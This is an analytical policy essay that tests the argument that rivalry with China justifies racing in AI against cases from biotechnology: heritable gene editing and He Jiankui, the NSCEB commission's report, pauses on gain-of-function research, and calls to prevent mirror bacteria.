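Heritable editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child carries the change in most or all cells and can pass it on. It could prevent a disease from running in a family, but descendants could also inherit any mistake.

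In pathogen-enhancing research, often called gain-of-function research, scientists make a virus or bacterium more contagious, deadlier or harder for the immune system to stop. They usually want to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic.

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which does not exist yet, would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect such a bacterium. Building one would go far beyond editing genes, but governments face the same question of whether to hold back if a rival might not.

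### "Sputnik 2.0" and the biotechnology commission

On 28 October 2016, a team in Chengdu led by the oncologist Lu You became the first to inject a person with CRISPR-edited cells, according to Scientific American's *CRISPR Gene-Editing Tested in a Person for the First Time*. The patient had aggressive lung cancer. The first American trial, planned for the University of Pennsylvania, had regulatory clearance but was unlikely to start before 2017. Carl June, an immunotherapy researcher at the university, predicted that the news would "trigger 'Sputnik 2.0'", a biomedical duel between the two countries (quoted in Fortune, 2016). He welcomed the competition because he thought it would lead to better treatments.

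Lu's team in China started first, but *First Chinese CRISPR gene therapy trial demonstrates safety* (Jakobsen, 2020) reports that June's team published its results two months earlier than Lu's. The sickle cell treatment came from an American company and its Swiss partner. China's early start gave it no lasting advantage over the United States, and doctors in both countries could learn from both trials.

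An opinion piece on the Genetic Literacy Project's website claims that the nations with the most effective gene-editing technologies will "quite literally, control the world". It also repeats a rumour that China is investing $300 billion in these technologies. That sum would be about six times the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health, so the claim needs much better evidence.

The most influential version of the argument is *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), a report by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to advise it. The commission's 11 members include Eric Schmidt, who had also cited China when he opposed an AI pause. NSCEB warned that the United States must act within three years or risk a setback it might never recover from. It wanted the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, and summed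 up its strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down".

NSCEB had good evidence that China was catching up. In 2010 American researchers published 45 per cent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology and Chinese researchers published 13 per cent. By 2023 the American share had fallen to 7 per cent and the Chinese share had risen to 60 per cent. Companies based in China launched 28 per cent of new clinical trials in 2023, up from 3 per cent ten years earlier. In an industry survey, 79 per cent of American biopharmaceutical companies said they depended on Chinese contractors for at least some manufacturing.

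These figures support the weak form of Prize, but NSCEB also asserts the strong form. It expects a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology and predicts that the United States could never catch up if China reached that moment first. But its own historical example suggests that a country can catch up, because the United States fell behind in military aviation before the First World War and still had enormous air power in the Second.

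NSCEB also imagines a Chinese cure for cancer that Beijing withholds during a crisis over Taiwan. The danger is real. American companies could reduce it by making more medicines at home, but editing embryos sooner would not help.

NSCEB uses the race argument to seek money, simpler regulation and restrictions on Chinese companies, but it would leave limits on the most dangerous work in place. It wants the United States to keep its ban on biological weapons and to work with China, where prudent, on standards that prevent accidents and misuse. It also wants ethical principles for the armed forces' use of biotechnology.

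Congress has adopted part of the programme. According to Goodwin (2025), a law firm, the defence act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to create a biotechnology office. The same act includes the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal money for biotechnology equipment and services that pose a security risk (MichBio, *Congress Enacts BIOSECURE Act*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, the commission made 49 recommendations. By 1 August 2026, NSCEB (2026) reported, 26 provisions that at least partly reflected them had become law, and the White House had included nine recommendations in executive actions. But supporters were still trying to add the national coordination office, one of the commission's main requests, to the next defence bill (NSCEB, *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*).

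The Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding to elite universities and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025). A government would hardly do this if it believed a three-year delay in biotechnology could be permanent. In June 2026 NSCEB complained that China was following the commission's advice faster than the United States was.

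### Restraint after He Jiankui

Chinese and American scientists agreed on restraint before anyone had made a gene-edited baby. In April 2015 a team in Guangzhou reported the first editing of human embryos, using embryos that could not develop into babies. That December the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted a summit in Washington with British and American academies. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed with heritable editing until it was safe and had broad public support.

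In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus. He Jiankui's method was also crude. Hunt (2026) explains in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that CRISPR normally cuts both strands of the DNA, which can cause large unintended changes in an embryo and even the loss of a chromosome.

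More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment on the day the news broke. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical approval documents. The case also revealed that a third baby had been born.

China then tightened its rules. Since March 2021 its criminal code has banned implanting a gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal, with a sentence of up to seven years in prison. In July 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines that ruled out clinical research on heritable editing. China still permits laboratory research on embryos, so it could resume heritable editing from a strong position if it lifted these restrictions.

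NSCEB nevertheless cites He as a reason to fear China. It calls him an "ostensibly rogue" scientist who went back to the lab after a brief imprisonment, and warns of genetically enhanced "super-soldiers". But a government that wanted gene-edited soldiers would be unlikely to imprison its most experienced specialist and make his method a crime. It is still reasonable to ask what Chinese officials knew, especially since a state newspaper briefly praised the births.

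In May 2025 two scientific societies, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, joined an industry group in calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. They have a commercial reason for restraint as well as an ethical one, because their members mostly develop treatments for patients already born, and a scandal over babies harmed by editing could ruin that work. They asked for a far longer pause than most people propose for AI, and rivalry with China hardly figured in the response.

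Some American companies want to move faster. In 2025 journalists identified three start-ups that wanted to edit embryos: Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and that one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Origin is testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Tie told NPR that her only aim is to help people have healthy children, but Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, suspects that such companies are really interested in improving babies.

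The technology has improved too. Base editing can change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and two studies published in 2026 used it to edit human embryos more precisely than ever before. Hunt quotes a stem-cell researcher who thought embryo editing was a non-starter six years earlier and now believes it might one day be possible in IVF. But about 70 countries still prohibit heritable editing. In the United States, Congress bars regulators from even considering a trial, and Tie hopes to persuade it to lift that ban.

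### Why governments did not race

No government is known to have started a programme to produce gene-edited people. One reason is that the military benefit is remote and uncertain. Researchers can correct a single faulty gene, but intelligence and endurance depend on many genetic variants, most with tiny effects.

The medical need is also smaller than the start-ups suggest. Many couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by testing their IVF embryos and choosing one without the mutation. This does not work for everyone. NPR met a couple who had produced only one healthy embryo in several rounds of IVF and lost the pregnancy. Families like this have a strong claim to better treatment, but helping them would not change the balance of power. According to *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing*, the stories of people with genetic diseases persuaded Jennifer Doudna,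 one of CRISPR's inventors, to drop her instinctive opposition to editing human genes.

Restraint was easier in heritable editing partly because it came early. When He Jiankui made his announcement, no large companies depended on the technology, so few people stood to lose money from a ban. AI companies, by contrast, have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and many of their investors expect rapid progress.

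That restraint could still fail. The legal scholar Alta Charo fears that parents will travel to clinics in countries with looser rules. But a clinic that edits a few embryos for foreign customers gives no government a lead, so this would justify better international rules rather than a national race. The New Atlantis' *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* warns that China's progress in AI is ending the West's long monopoly on setting bioethical norms. If so, the United States has a reason to stay influential in biology, but racing to develop heritable editing would weaken its own norm against it.

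### Whether AI is different

Gene editing differs from AI most clearly in how long a lead takes to produce an advantage. Suppose one country starts editing a tenth of its babies in 2030 and its rival starts in 2035. If people work from 20 to 65, by 2055 the first country will have edited workers in five of the 45 working age groups, or about 1.1 per cent of its workforce, while its rival will have none. The gap will stay at 1.1 percentage points for the next 40 years, then disappear as the rival catches up. Even this small gap assumes an implausibly large programme, since less than 3 per cent of American births now involve IVF.

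The United States could therefore let China go first, watch how the children developed, and start a few years later if the editing proved safe and useful. Waiting might be much riskier with AI, because a lead could matter within months, particularly in cyberwarfare. This difference gives supporters of the race argument their best answer to the objection that their reasoning would also justify speeding up gene editing, as long as they can show that an AI lead would be decisive in that time.

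Soldiers are a partial exception, because a government could try to edit the muscles or blood of adults and might see results within a year or two. This would extend the practice of treating a patient's own cells, without requiring edited babies. The gains would probably be modest, drugs can already provide some of them, and a rival could copy the method.

Advances in gene editing also build on each other more slowly than advances in AI. AI systems might help build better AI systems every few months. Edited children could in theory grow up to invent better gene editing, but each round would take about 25 years, enough time for 50 generations of AI models at one every six months. Even very clever researchers have to wait for cells to grow and for trials to follow patients.

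NSCEB expects AI to compress decades of breakthroughs in biology into a few years. It may be right about designing proteins, but somebody would still have to check whether edited people stayed healthy. And if AI made most of the breakthroughs, the compounding advantage would come from having better AI. That would strengthen the case for leading in AI, but it wouldn't be a reason to edit embryos sooner.

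Knowledge leaks in both gene editing and AI. American and European researchers invented CRISPR gene editing in 2012, and four years later a Chinese team became the first to use it in a patient. Lawfare similarly describes AI knowledge as leaky. Supporters of the race argument therefore need a specific reason to claim that a lead in AI would last longer than one in gene editing, such as China's shortage of advanced chips.

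Another possible difference between gene editing and AI is that a contagious pathogen can infect the people who made it. Most weapons hurt mainly the enemy, so their owner gains by having more of them, but an engineered virus could cross every border. This distinguishes pathogens from AI tools that people can control. Anyone who expects to lose control of superintelligence would see no such difference, because losing control would also harm the country that built it.

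The argument is also stronger for AI because it is harder for governments to separate the dangerous work from the useful work. Doctors can treat sickle cell disease without editing embryos, but the same frontier model can help a scientist find a drug, a hacker break into a hospital and a company build the model's successor. A pause on frontier AI would therefore give up more of value than a ban on heritable editing does, though how much more depends on how well existing models would serve during the pause.

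Some people think competition could never justify heritable editing, because it subjects a child to a risky experiment without consent. In their view, experimenting on prisoners would likewise be wrong even if China did it. Supporters of the race argument could reply that training an AI model wrongs nobody in this way. Those who think the training could kill everyone would say that it also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it.

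### Pathogens and mirror bacteria

Heritable editing is a weak test of Persistence, because China has its own ban. Research that enhances pathogens is a better test, because a government could hide it in ordinary laboratories, as the Soviet Union did, and nobody could rule out that China was doing the same.

American scientists and governments have paused this work anyway. In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. The following January, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. In 2013 a Chinese team reported making 127 hybrids of bird flu and human flu, some of which spread between guinea pigs. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for three years for research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, rather than trying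 to catch up.

Trump imposed another pause in May 2025. He ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy, and to end such funding in China. The order covered only federally funded work, so it was narrower than a national ban. But it was still unilateral, because he did not wait for China, the country he most wants to beat in AI, to stop its own research.

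The best explanation is that Trump takes the danger from pathogens seriously. His administration holds that Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, whereas he has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. His two policies are consistent if Ranking is true for AI and false for pathogens. But then his reason for refusing an AI pause must be that AI is safe enough, and "whoever wins wins" does not show that.

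Supporters of pathogen-enhancing research say it can show which mutations to look for in wild viruses and help prepare vaccines. NSCEB argues more generally that mastering biotechnology is the best defence against biological weapons. That may well be true, but a country can develop faster vaccines and better surveillance without creating a more contagious virus. A laboratory accident could also cancel any benefit of the research. The flu that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to a strain from about 1950, and many virologists think it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

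The claim that pathogens hurt their makers has some exceptions. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and NSCEB worries about diseases engineered to attack American crops. A government might vaccinate its own people before releasing a virus. But it could hardly vaccinate more than a billion people in secret, and the virus could evolve to evade the vaccine. These possibilities make an attack more plausible, but the United States could not protect its crops by engineering the same disease.

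Mirror bacteria are the strongest example of restraint despite rivalry. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating them and published a 299-page technical report. Several of the scientists had considered mirror organisms a worthwhile long-term goal but changed their minds after examining the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They thought making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade and a large investment.

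The danger is uncertain, because nobody has seen how a mirror bacterium behaves. It could use fewer nutrients, so it might not survive outside a laboratory. But if it did, it might resist predators and most medicines, and it could spread through people, animals and plants. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who says that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this, but that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban and others would accept heavy restrictions.

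In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reverse the race argument. They want the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. RAND, which published the strategy, says the aim is to prevent the creation of mirror life "by anyone, anywhere".

Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a rival's programme has a 5 per cent chance of accidentally releasing a mirror bacterium. If the United States starts an equally risky programme, the chance of at least one release rises to just under 10 per cent. An American mirror bacterium would not cure infections from a Chinese one or deter China from making it. The extra risk would bring no benefit, so the United States does better not to start a programme, whatever its rival does.

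Restraint also gives up little here, because scientists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without building a living cell. The Straits Times article recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and limiting work aimed at mirror life, while allowing those molecules. Kalra and colleagues want to treat even countermeasures as a fallback, with limits on the research. This is probably wise, since anyone who made a mirror bacterium to test a defence would have created the danger.

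### When the argument carries over

The table applies the five premises to each field.

| | Patient's own cells | Heritable editing | Pathogen-enhancing research | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Weak form only: medicines and exports | Small and decades away | Small, since safer research gives most of the defence | None known |
| Persistence | True | False for the Chinese state at present | Possibly true and hard to check | Unknown, but nobody is close |
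| Margin | True for a long pause | False, since a late start costs little | Hardly matters, since the lead is worth little | False, since there is no lead to lose |
| Ranking | True if trials are careful | False | False | False |
| No other means | True, though few people want a pause | False, since both countries already have bans | Partly true, since inspection is hard | Probably false, since there is time for controls |

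The race argument comes closest to working for the treatment of patients' own cells. There it only supports continuing careful trials, which patients need and nobody finds absurd. For the other three fields, Prize and Ranking both fail, so the race argument does not justify speeding up. Persistence may well be true for pathogens, but restraint is still the better choice.

These cases suggest when the race argument carries over to a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. All of these conditions have to hold:

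- A lead pays off before the rival can copy it, and the benefit comes from being ahead, not just from having the technology.
- There is evidence that the rival would continue this particular kind of research. Hostility, or skill in a related field, is not enough.
- The proposed pause is long enough to use up the lead.
- Having the technology protects a country from the rival's version by more than a second developer adds to the danger.
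- Governments cannot stop the dangerous work while keeping the useful work, and neither an agreement nor controls on the rival would be enough.

The comparison with gene editing succeeds against anyone who opposes an AI pause simply because China is competing and would not stop. The same reasoning would support making viruses more contagious if China were doing so, or building mirror bacteria if China tried to. The comparison succeeds equally against the claim that whoever leads in an important technology wins everything, a claim the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) has already made about biotechnology.

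Someone can consistently support racing in AI and restraint in biology if they believe that a few months' lead in AI could decide a cyberwar, that American AI would help to defend against Chinese AI, and that people can keep both under control. None of this is true of embryos or mirror bacteria. But someone who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence should treat it much like a mirror bacterium, and a Chinese programme would then not be a good reason to start an American one.
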